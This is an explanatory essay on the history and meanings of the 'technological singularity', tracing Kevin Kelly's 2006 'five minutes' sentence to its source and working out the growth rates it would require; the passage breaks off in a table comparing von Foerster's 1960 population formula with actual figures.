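# The Technological Singularity, Faster-than-Human Minds and Kevin Kelly's "Five Minutes" Quotation

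## Where the idea of a technological singularity comes from

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period when machine intelligence drives change too fast for human affairs to continue as before. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the idea in the early 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. Some writers define it by the speed of change, others by the arrival of minds more capable than human ones.

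The word "singularity" has other senses too, and much of the argument about it comes from mixing them. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine from the literature, ranging from a general speeding-up of technology to progress that becomes infinite. Most of these draw on an older use of the word in mathematics or physics.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

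In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) gives the example of 1/(1 − t). The function equals 1 when t is 0, 10 when t is 0.9, and 1,000 when t is 0.999. At t = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the function has no value. However large a number one picks, the function passes it before t reaches 1.

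If t stands for time, this is hyperbolic growth. The quantity's doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponentially growing quantity, such as savings at a fixed rate of compound interest, has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity. In the table, both quantities start at 1, and the exponential one doubles once a year.

| Years elapsed (t) | Exponential growth, 2^t | Hyperbolic growth, 1/(1 − t) | Time the hyperbolic quantity needs to double again |
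|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 183 days |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 | 91 days |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 4 | 46 days |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 | 18 days |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 | 44 hours |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 4.4 hours |
| 1 | 2 | no value | none |

The exponential quantity is 2 at the end of the first year and keeps growing, to about a thousand after ten years and about a million after twenty. The hyperbolic formula stops applying after the first year, because past t = 1 it gives negative numbers, which mean nothing for a population or a stock of knowledge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, describes a narrow class of formulas between the two that grow faster than every exponential but never reach infinity, so faster-than-exponential growth does not by itself imply a singular date.

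People were extrapolating history towards infinity long before anyone spoke of a technological singularity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the American historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. Adams later applied the law to thought, and in 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Time magazine reported that Heinz von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. According to work that Sandberg reviews, population growth left this hyperbolic path in the 1970s.

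A curve can fit a long stretch of the past and still fail near its own singularity. Sandberg and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore both treat the infinite point as a warning that the model leaves out some factor that must take over before that date. Sandberg lists infinite progress among the nine meanings of "singularity" but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible, so the objection that nothing real can become infinite applies to almost no one who uses the term. Walsh makes the better objection that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which has no singular point. Walsh also notes that the label depends on how intelligence is measured, since exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one. There is no agreed unit of intelligence that would settle which scale to use.

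The physical sense of the word concerns black holes. When a large enough star dies, it collapses until its gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999), an essay from a book on long-term thinking, explains the two terms that futurists took from this picture. The event horizon is the region where light and everything else disappears from view. The singularity is the "beyond-dense anomaly" at the centre. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future" would fail there.

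In theory, density becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole. Gravity at the horizon may be enormous but is finite, and an observer outside cannot see past the horizon. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses the horizon to explain what futurists mean by a break in history: people before the break cannot foresee events after it. Unlike a comparison with the centre, this one does not require any quantity to become infinite, and it does not depend on a particular growth curve.

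### Von Neumann's conversation

Histories of the term usually begin with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. The evidence for this is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

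The sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though later writers tend to treat it as von Neumann's own; Eden calls it his "canonical definition". Ulam did not date the conversation or say who else took part. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft of the memoir as hasty and uncorrected, with time left for changes. The sentence comes directly after von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. The passage does not mention thinking machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. This evidence supports crediting him only with having noticed acceleration and wondered where it led.

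Ulam and von Neumann probably had the mathematical meaning in mind, though this is a guess because Ulam left the phrase unexplained. Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a standard term in their field for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Eden argues that futurists took the word from black holes instead, but that seems doubtful for Ulam's sentence, since the name "black hole" did not come into general use until the 1960s.

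### Vinge's superhuman minds

Vinge's idea of the singularity clearly draws on physics. Vinge (1944–2024) was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Vinge, Vernor*, and had published science fiction since 1965. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he remembered first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".

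In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a turning point that nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. From then on, people would no longer be able to understand the world. Vinge had run into this problem as a novelist. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

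Brand summarises a plot that Vinge built around this difficulty in his mid-1980s fiction. A few characters come out of devices that had isolated them from time and find that everyone else has vanished from the Earth. They work out from what remains that innovations which once took years had begun to arrive within months, then within days, before the record stopped.

In March 1993 Vinge set out the argument at length for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its cause would be the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and Vinge saw four ways in which this might come about:

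- Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces as "Intelligence Amplification" and thought this was probably the easier route, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in human beings. Having several routes also made Vinge more confident, since if one failed, the others would remain open.

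Vinge also expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware, on which three of the four routes largely depended, had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making the same thirty-year prediction for thirty years. To avoid the same criticism, Vinge gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, and the range has four years left.

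These dates rested on a trend in hardware and on guesses about how much computing power a mind requires, so they were less certain than the precise range may suggest. Vinge reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 thought hardware would match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority believed that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge expected the software to be harder still, with "lots of false starts", and so placed the arrival of self-aware machines some time after the hardware had overtaken the brain.

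In the same paper, Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge was drawing on the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book forecast a golden age in which progress comes to an end. If humans do all the inventing and must also absorb what others invent, the capacity of their minds limits the whole process, however good their tools become. Stent himself said that the appearance of an intelligence beyond the human would be enough to overturn his forecast.

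Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that such an intelligence would make the difference. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to be tested by survival in the real world. People can try out a course of action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran these mental trials much faster still would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals. It could also make minds better than itself, on an even shorter timescale, a runaway process that the British mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In Vinge's account, the fast progress of a singularity results from superhuman intelligence, so fast progress with people still in charge would not count as one, however many new machines it produced.

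The analogy explains why a change in who does the thinking might matter more than a change in the tools. It is weaker evidence that the change would be fast, because humans did not gain their advantage over other animals in a month or two. Vinge offered little else to show that the next step would be abrupt, and he wrote of the period just after the singularity, "I have only analogies to point to."

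### Three meanings of the word

Kurzweil gave the word a broader meaning. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the Singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected this to happen as people merged with their technology, until no distinction remained between human and machine.

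Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period, whereas Vinge defines it as an event, and Kurzweil's definition centres on the pace of change. Kurzweil also borrowed from both of the older meanings, illustrating the word in the 2005 chapter with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and then with a black hole. But Kurzweil's own curves are exponential, and Kurzweil states explicitly in the chapter that growth rates will remain finite. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor for people's inability, at their present level of intelligence, to comprehend so radical a shift. Kurzweil's meaning therefore rests on the comparison with a black hole's horizon, and 1/x is only an illustration.

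By 2007, people were mixing up the various uses of "singularity" so much that it annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI. He sorted the uses into three schools in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation that supported his work. According to Sandberg, Nick Bostrom had noticed much the same groups in 1998, but this report uses Yudkowsky's names. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

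The first school is accelerating change. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as the school's leading advocate.

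Yudkowsky places Vinge under the heading "event horizon." On this view, human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. The strong form of this view is that nobody can predict anything about a world shaped by smarter minds, just as a person could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

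Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces minds far beyond the human.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the present trend in computing power to 2099 means predicting a world that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after smarter minds take it over, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. The *Epilogue* (2005) to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* makes such a forecast, putting civilisation's computing power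 in 2099 at 10^60 calculations per second, and in the same sentence asks how people with present-day brains could imagine what such a civilisation would think and do.

The core claims are compatible, but one can also be true without the others. Computer chips, for example, show acceleration without the other two. Walsh notes that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975. For most of that time, human engineers designed the chips and could roughly predict what the next generation would offer.

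Deep Blue is a small example of an event horizon without runaway self-improvement. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with moves that onlookers could not have predicted, but it did not design a successor. Sandberg describes how the same thing could happen on a large scale. Suppose that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. For a long time people would notice little, because they are poor at distinguishing between low levels of intelligence. Once machine intelligence rose past the narrow human range, people would live among minds they could not follow, even though progress had never sped up.

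An intelligence explosion does not require a long history of accelerating technological progress. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or a small group pulls ahead, from a global one that involves the whole economy. A program that redesigned itself in a single laboratory could undergo explosive growth in intelligence even if progress in medicine, transport and energy had all slowed down, and nobody could have foreseen it from a chart of general technological progress.

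Yudkowsky regarded the event horizon as the original meaning because Vinge coined the term. That is fair for the 1983 column, but the 1993 paper is harder to place because it describes superhuman minds as the cause of faster progress, a runaway and the failure of existing models. Sandberg counts it among the works that use several meanings at once. Eden considers such overlap normal, and concluded after several years of conferences and an edited volume that all careful accounts include acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in human history. The discontinuity is the most contested element. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may well emerge, but sees no reason to rank that step above the earlier appearances of complex systems in cosmic history.

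## Kevin Kelly's "five minutes" sentence: its source, wording and use

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, described the singularity more briefly than Vinge or Kurzweil, and in more extreme terms. With its arrival, "all the change in the last millions years," he wrote in January 2006, "will be superceded by the change in the next five minutes." (Both errors are Kelly's.) He was reviewing Kurzweil's book and summing up its main idea, so his sentence is closer to Kurzweil's meaning of "singularity" than to Vinge's. It describes the pace of change and does not mention intelligence. A later writer presented the summary as Kelly's own definition.

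### The review and its date

The sentence comes from a page on Cool Tools, a site where Kelly recommends tools and books. The page is titled *The Singularity is Near*, subtitled "Accelerating into utopia" and signed "KK". It is dated 18 January 2006, about four months after Viking published Kurzweil's book of the same name on 22 September 2005. It contains one paragraph of review, followed by excerpts from the book.

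*Best of 2005 Press Praise*, a list of press coverage on Kurzweil's website, gives the same date for the review. It also includes a Boing Boing item, dated 17 January, about "good books" on Cool Tools. If that item referred to the Kurzweil review, the review was online at least a day before the date on its page. This is fairly likely, because a blogger who copied out the full review on 18 January, in a post titled *Kurzweil* (2006), credited Boing Boing for it.

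The Cool Tools page from January 2006 is the earliest known text that contains the sentence, though Kelly may have used the line earlier in a talk or conversation. A later Viking text of Kurzweil's book opens with several pages of praise, including Kelly's entire review, but its copyright page gives no year later than 2005. A reader with only that copy might reasonably conclude that Kelly wrote the words for the book's launch. But the same pages cite a newspaper's list of the best nonfiction of 2005, which is very unlikely to predate the book. The front matter of the first edition, which bears typesetting stamps from 7 July 2005, contains no praise, so Viking must have added the review later.

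When Kelly called the singularity "a new idea, not widely known", he presumably meant new to the general public, because he already knew of it himself. According to a database of predictions at Elon University, he had interviewed Vinge for *Wired* in 1995. Three years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists Kelly among them. In the review itself, Kelly credits Kurzweil with uniting strands of an idea that had been circulating for decades.

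### Four wordings

Kelly's sentence contains a grammatical error, "last millions years", and a common misspelling, "superceded". People who copied it corrected one, both or neither, so four wordings exist. Besides the blog post and the later Viking text, the sentence appears on a page of Kurzweil's website, *Praise for The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, and on Penguin Random House's page for the paperback, *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*. The blogger Nikola Danaylov also includes it in his list *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012).

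| Text | Date | Time span | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's review on Cool Tools | 18 January 2006 | "last millions years" | "superceded" |
| Blog copy, *Kurzweil* | 18 January 2006 | "last millions years" | "superseded" |
| Praise page on Kurzweil's website | undated | "last millions years" | "superseded" |
| Later Viking text of Kurzweil's book | after the first edition | "last million years" | "superceded" |
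| Penguin Random House page | undated | "last million years" | "superceded" |
| Danaylov's list | 18 April 2012 | "last million years" | "superseded" |

The blog and Kurzweil's website both have the correct spelling but the uncorrected grammar. Each copyist may have fixed the spelling separately, both may have used Boing Boing's version, or Kelly's page may have had the correct spelling at first. None of this affects the meaning.

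The other correction does affect the meaning. "Last millions years" could be a slip for "last million years" or for "last millions of years", and the second would make the claim both larger and vaguer. Viking chose "million". Its editors evidently read the review with some care, since they also corrected the spelling of Paul Ehrlich's name and added a missing "the", although they left "superceded" uncorrected. Anyone who calculates with one million years is relying on the editors' reading of what Kelly meant. That reading is probably right, because dropping one letter is the smallest change that makes the phrase grammatical.

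Danaylov's version has "million", like the book, so he probably took the sentence from the book or the publisher's page. He would have found the rest of the review in either place.

### What Kelly was saying about the book

Kelly gave three reasons why Kurzweil's book would become "a seminal document". It introduced an idea that few people knew, the idea was about as big as an idea can be, and it called for an informed response. The five-minutes sentence is part of the second reason. Kelly placed it after "the Singularity" and a dash to convey how big the idea was.

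Kelly went on to say that Kurzweil's claims were so well documented and argued, and so "plausible in small detail", that they deserved an equally thorough reply. He also called them "so outrageous that if true" they would mean the end of the world as we know it and the start of Utopia. As the words "if true" indicate, the earlier sentence reports what Kelly took Kurzweil to predict, and Kelly left open whether it would happen.

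Kelly himself was sceptical. Within four months he had published an essay against the idea, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on his blog, The Technium. Kurzweil replied on 3 May 2006 with *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. According to Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Kelly still holds that people can see a singularity only in retrospect.

The review ends by comparing the influence of Kurzweil's book to that of Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which Kelly calls "upsetting" and dates to 1972, though it came out in 1968. Kelly expected Kurzweil's book to be among the most cited of the decade, and thought readers would have to start with it, "fan or foe". Ehrlich's book warned that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and famine on that scale did not occur. Kelly does not mention this, and his comparison does not depend on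 whether Kurzweil's forecasts turned out to be right.

Kelly's five-minutes sentence is a loose summary of Kurzweil. In one of the excerpts below the review, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when technology "appears to be expanding at infinite speed". Kelly's sentence conveys that impression fairly, but Kurzweil adds in the same passage that growth rates would remain finite, though "extraordinarily large", without saying how large. In another excerpt he gives far milder figures, estimating that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the next twenty-five years would bring as much progress as a century at the current rate.

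None of the excerpts mentions five minutes, so the figure seems to be Kelly's own. His "Utopia" also doesn't quite match Kurzweil's view. In his definition of the Singularity, which Danaylov quotes, Kurzweil calls the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian". Kelly had one paragraph to describe a 672-page book, and he emphasized the scale of the idea at the expense of its details.

### How the summary became a definition

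Danaylov's list runs in rough chronological order from 1847 to the 2000s. Despite its title, it contains sixteen definitions, because in the seventeenth entry Danaylov invites readers to offer their own. The eleventh definition is Kelly's. Danaylov introduces the sentence with "Singularity is the point at which" but keeps these words outside the quotation marks, so the quotation is accurate apart from the corrected slips. He does not say that it comes from a book review, that it summarises someone else's idea or that Kelly had doubts about that idea.

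The tenth entry in Danaylov's list is Kurzweil's definition, so the list presents one view of the singularity as two separate definitions, first in Kurzweil's words and then in Kelly's paraphrase. The list is not evidence that Kelly shared Kurzweil's expectations, because Kelly was paraphrasing them.

The added words also change what the sentence claims. Kelly wrote of the "next" five minutes without saying when they begin. He obviously had in mind some moment later than the review's publication, since nothing of the kind happened in the five minutes after it. Danaylov's "point at which" supplies a starting moment, which makes the sentence easier to understand on its own. It also turns the singularity into an instant, whereas Kurzweil had defined it as a period.

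The list's fourth entry contains Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, another summary that later writers turned into a definition. Danaylov is more careful there and writes of an "alleged definition". He prefers Vinge's version to Kelly's, and he closes by remarking that "we really do not know what the singularity is".

There is little evidence that the five-minutes sentence became a common definition. Searches of the web, Wikipedia, research papers and news turn up only one example of its use as a definition, Danaylov's blog post. These searches miss most talks and podcasts and many printed books, so there may well be others. In March 2013 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reused the introduction to Danaylov's list of definitions for its *Panel on The Technological Singularity* (2013), but left out the definitions. Far more people have probably read the sentence in Kurzweil's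 book, where it is part of an endorsement.

### Why the sentence is striking, and what it leaves out

Most of the sentence's effect comes from the contrast between a million years and five minutes. A million years is more than three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, too long for anyone to have a feel for. The word "next" also implies that the five minutes start now, which leaves the reader no time to prepare. The contrast is so great that readers can easily accept the comparison without asking what Kelly is comparing.

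Kelly compares amounts of "change" but gives no unit for it. It might mean growth in population, energy use, scientific knowledge or computing power, and these have grown at very different rates. People's tools hardly changed for most of the million years, so a count of inventions would put nearly all of the change in the last few thousand years, and much of it in the last few centuries. On that measure, the next five minutes would have to contain almost as much change if the sentence said "the last ten thousand years" instead. If "change" also includes the evolution of the human body and brain, the earlier part of the million years matters a good deal more.

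"Superseded" is ambiguous too. Kelly compares the change in one period with the change in another, which suggests he meant that there would be more change in the five minutes than in the million years. Most people will read the sentence this way, and only on this reading is it a definite claim about the speed of progress. But "superseded" ordinarily means replaced or made obsolete, as cars superseded horse-drawn carriages. In that sense, a single event that made everything earlier irrelevant could make the sentence true, even if the event were not an advance. A large nuclear war, for example, could destroy much of what people have built within hours.

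Vinge had already written in his 1993 paper that developments people had thought might come only in "a million years" (if ever) would probably happen in the next century. The resemblance to Kelly's sentence is mostly superficial. Kelly's million years are in the past and contain change that really happened, while Vinge's are in the future and are a figure of speech for how long people expected some very difficult things to take, as his quotation marks and "if ever" indicate. A sceptic who says that a machine will not write a good novel for a million years is not making a calculation, and can be wrong by a factor of ten thousand without the world having sped up at all.

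The shorter spans differ even more, since a century contains about ten and a half million five-minute periods. Vinge did consider faster transitions. In the same passage he wrote that the old rules might be thrown away "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and he mentioned a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Bear in which major changes take only hours. But he qualified the first remark and took the second from fiction, and he allowed a hundred years for the specific developments he predicted. Kelly's summary gives a precise and much shorter time for the whole process, without qualification. Kelly knew Vinge's work and may have had the passage in mind, but nothing in the review shows that he did.

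An older use of "five minutes" appears in *Erewhon*, an 1872 satire by the English novelist Samuel Butler. The narrator quotes a treatise by a writer who fears that machines will one day become conscious. The writer argues that machines have advanced far in a few hundred years, while animals and plants have changed slowly. Compared with the whole of the past, the writer adds, the more advanced machines belong less to yesterday than to "the last five minutes, so to speak". Although the treatise is a warning about the future, the phrase describes how recently complex machines appeared and doesn't predict how quickly the next ones will.

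The words "so to speak" mark the five minutes as figurative. Butler's writer then supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years. If five minutes stand for the last three hundred years, those twenty million years become about seven and a half months. Popular writers still compress long spans of time in this way. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computing, fits the history of the universe into one calendar year, with the first modern humans appearing a little over a minute before midnight on 31 December. Cold Takes' *Olden, the imaginary billion year old version of me* shrinks a billion years to something like a human lifetime, so that the last few hundred years become "a few minutes ago".

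The five minutes and million years in Kelly's sentence are literal, so it can be true only if change becomes enormously faster. In a scaled-down history, minutes stand for centuries, and anyone who knows the dates can check the proportions. Readers familiar with such histories may mistake Kelly's sentence for another one, especially in Danaylov's list, where Butler's passage is the second entry.

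## How fast change would have to be for the sentence to be true

Kelly published no arithmetic for the five-minutes sentence. The calculations below treat it as a claim about speed and are this reference's own unless attributed to someone else.

A million years contains about 105 billion five-minute periods. For the next five minutes to bring more change than the past million years, the average rate of change during those minutes would have to be more than about 105 billion times the average over the million years.

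That number understates the current pace of change. Little changed for most of the million years, so anything that grows quickly today is already far above the average. World economic output doubles roughly every twenty years, so in absolute terms it now grows about 35,000 times as fast as its million-year average. Doubling time is a better measure because one can compare it directly with five minutes.

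### Growth with a constant doubling time

Faster Than Normal's *Exponential growth* retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square as on the one before. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. The eighth, for example, holds 128 grains, and the first seven hold 127 in total.

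In exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as the whole of the past did. Suppose a quantity is N now and doubles every T minutes. Over the next five minutes it will grow by N × (2^(5/T) − 1). Its growth over the whole past is N, so the next five minutes match the past when 2^(5/T) equals 2, or when T is five. For exponential growth to make Kelly's sentence true, then, the doubling time must be five minutes or less.

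If something doubled every five minutes, all but a thousandth of its growth would have happened in the last fifty minutes. It therefore makes no difference whether Kelly meant one million years or several, and he could just as well have written "the last week."

A constant doubling time also makes the sentence either always true or never true. World output has more or less satisfied a twenty-year version of it since the middle of the twentieth century. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists doublings of output that took 20 years up to 1960, 15 years up to 1975 and 20 years up to 1995. During that time, people could have said that the change of the last million years would be superseded by the change of the next twenty, and they would have been about right. (Whether an exponential curve can have a special moment at all is what Kelly and Kurzweil later disagreed about.)

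### When doubling times shrink

The sentence can be false at first and become true later only if the doubling time shrinks. Hyperbolic growth is the simplest case. Let the quantity be C/(t* − t), with time in minutes, where C is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Ten minutes before t* the quantity is C/10, and five minutes later it has doubled to C/5, so the sentence becomes true ten minutes before t*. An hour before t*, the next five minutes would add only 9 per cent.

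The same thing happens in steps if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two years however many doublings there are. By the end of the first year, the quantity has doubled only once. The seventeenth doubling takes about eight minutes and the eighteenth about four, so the eighteenth is the first to take less than five. It begins about eight minutes before the two years are up.

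Halving the doubling time at every step is a strong assumption. The next table compares it with weaker ones, all starting from a doubling time of one year.

| Length of successive doublings | First doubling under five minutes | Growth before it begins | When the series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | none | – | never |
| Each half as long as the last | 18th | 131,000-fold | after 2 years |
| Each 10 per cent shorter than the last | 111th | 10^33-fold | after 10 years |
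| 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year … | 105,193rd | a number with over 31,000 digits | never |

In the last row, the doubling time falls below five minutes after about twelve years, although the formula never reaches infinity. The sentence could therefore be true without a mathematical singularity. But the number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so nothing physical could grow by the factor in that row. Even the 10 per cent case requires a great deal of growth. The sentence is much easier to satisfy if doubling times shrink steeply, because the quantity then needs to grow less before its doubling time reaches five minutes.

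None of this arithmetic gives a reason for doubling times to shrink, though machines that improve their own design are the usual candidate.

### What one counts

Kelly gave no unit for "change", so how much faster it would have to be depends on what one counts. For computing, Walsh gives a doubling time for computations per joule as well as the one for transistors. For science, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) quotes figures that date from 1963. For population, Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 0.83 per cent growth in 2026, a doubling time of 84 years.

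| Quantity | Doubling time | Speed-up needed to double in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per joule | 19 months | 170,000-fold |
| Transistors on a chip | 2 years | 210,000-fold |
| Engineers in the United States | 10 years | 1.1 million-fold |
| Scientific journals | 15 years | 1.6 million-fold |
| "Important" discoveries | 20 years | 2.1 million-fold |
| World economic output | about 20 years | 2.1 million-fold |
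| World population | 84 years | 8.8 million-fold |

The fastest-growing quantities are also the furthest from daily life. Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that the computing power a given sum could buy had doubled every couple of years, yet someone typing on a new computer would notice only a small improvement. If "change" is measured in transistors, the sentence could come true while most people's lives stayed much the same.

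The sentence can never be true of some measures of living conditions. No one could read a million years ago and most adults can read now, so the share of adults who still have to learn is smaller than the share who already have. Literacy can therefore never again change as much as it already has. The same is true of any measure with an upper limit once it has passed the halfway mark.

One could also measure change proportionally, so that growing from one million people to two million counts as much as growing from four billion to eight billion. By the numbers in Hanson's article, output has doubled about 21 times in the last million years. For the sentence to be true, output would have to double more than 21 times in five minutes, or about once every 14 seconds.

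### Hanson's growth modes

Five minutes is also far shorter than any timescale economists have found in the record of world output. Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long and others that reach back two million years. For most of that time, the estimates are of population, which is a reasonable substitute for output because most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson found that three exponential "modes" described the 54 data points well, with an average error of 1.7 per cent. A single hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and went to infinity in 2004.

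| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years. The model treated this as the middle of a slow transition to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years. That acceleration has not happened. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, output has taken more than 20 years to double since 1995.

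Each mode in the table grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if another mode appeared with a similar speed-up, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The later IEEE Spectrum article gives a range of a week to a month, based on past speed-ups of 60-fold to 250-fold. But applying those speed-ups to the article's own 15-year doubling time gives about three weeks to three months.

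Hanson illustrated the faster version with a mode that first shows up in growth figures in 2041. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. Kelly's sentence makes the same kind of comparison, but over five minutes instead of six years. Even after the transition, the economy would take 1.3 to 2.3 weeks to double, which is 2,600 to 4,600 times too long for Kelly's sentence. A second speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to between one and three hours, and it would take a third to bring it below five minutes.

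The argument for even one more transition rests on very few earlier ones. Hanson did not predict three more, and he called it unreasonable to expect an infinite series. He tested the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The three-mode model then predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold, and the prediction was too low mainly because the model put the transition to industry some forty years too late. A simpler sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. Hanson concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

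Living things can double much faster than economies. According to Faster Than Normal, bacteria can divide every twenty minutes, but that is still four times too slow. They also cannot sustain that rate. A single bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and if its descendants kept doubling, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

Factories take far longer to double than bacteria, because they have to produce a lot of equipment first. If a country's buildings and machines were worth three years of its output, and its people consumed nothing and turned all that output into more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. To double in five minutes, it would have to produce its own value about every seven minutes instead of every three years.

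### A hyperbola that met its date

Von Foerster and colleagues' 1960 forecast of infinite population is an unusually clean test of a hyperbolic fit, because its date has passed. The simplest population model assumes growth by a fixed percentage each year, which gives an exponential. Biologists often let the percentage fall as numbers rise, since crowded animals compete for food, and the curve then levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed instead that the percentage rises with human numbers. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural hazards.

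They fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In their formula, t is the year:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola discussed above. The estimates typically deviated from it by about 7 per cent.

The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the thirteenth was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also pointed out that the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

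The table below compares the formula's values with population figures from Gibbs, Statistics Times and the mathematician Sarah Hart's *News just in* (2026).

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion |
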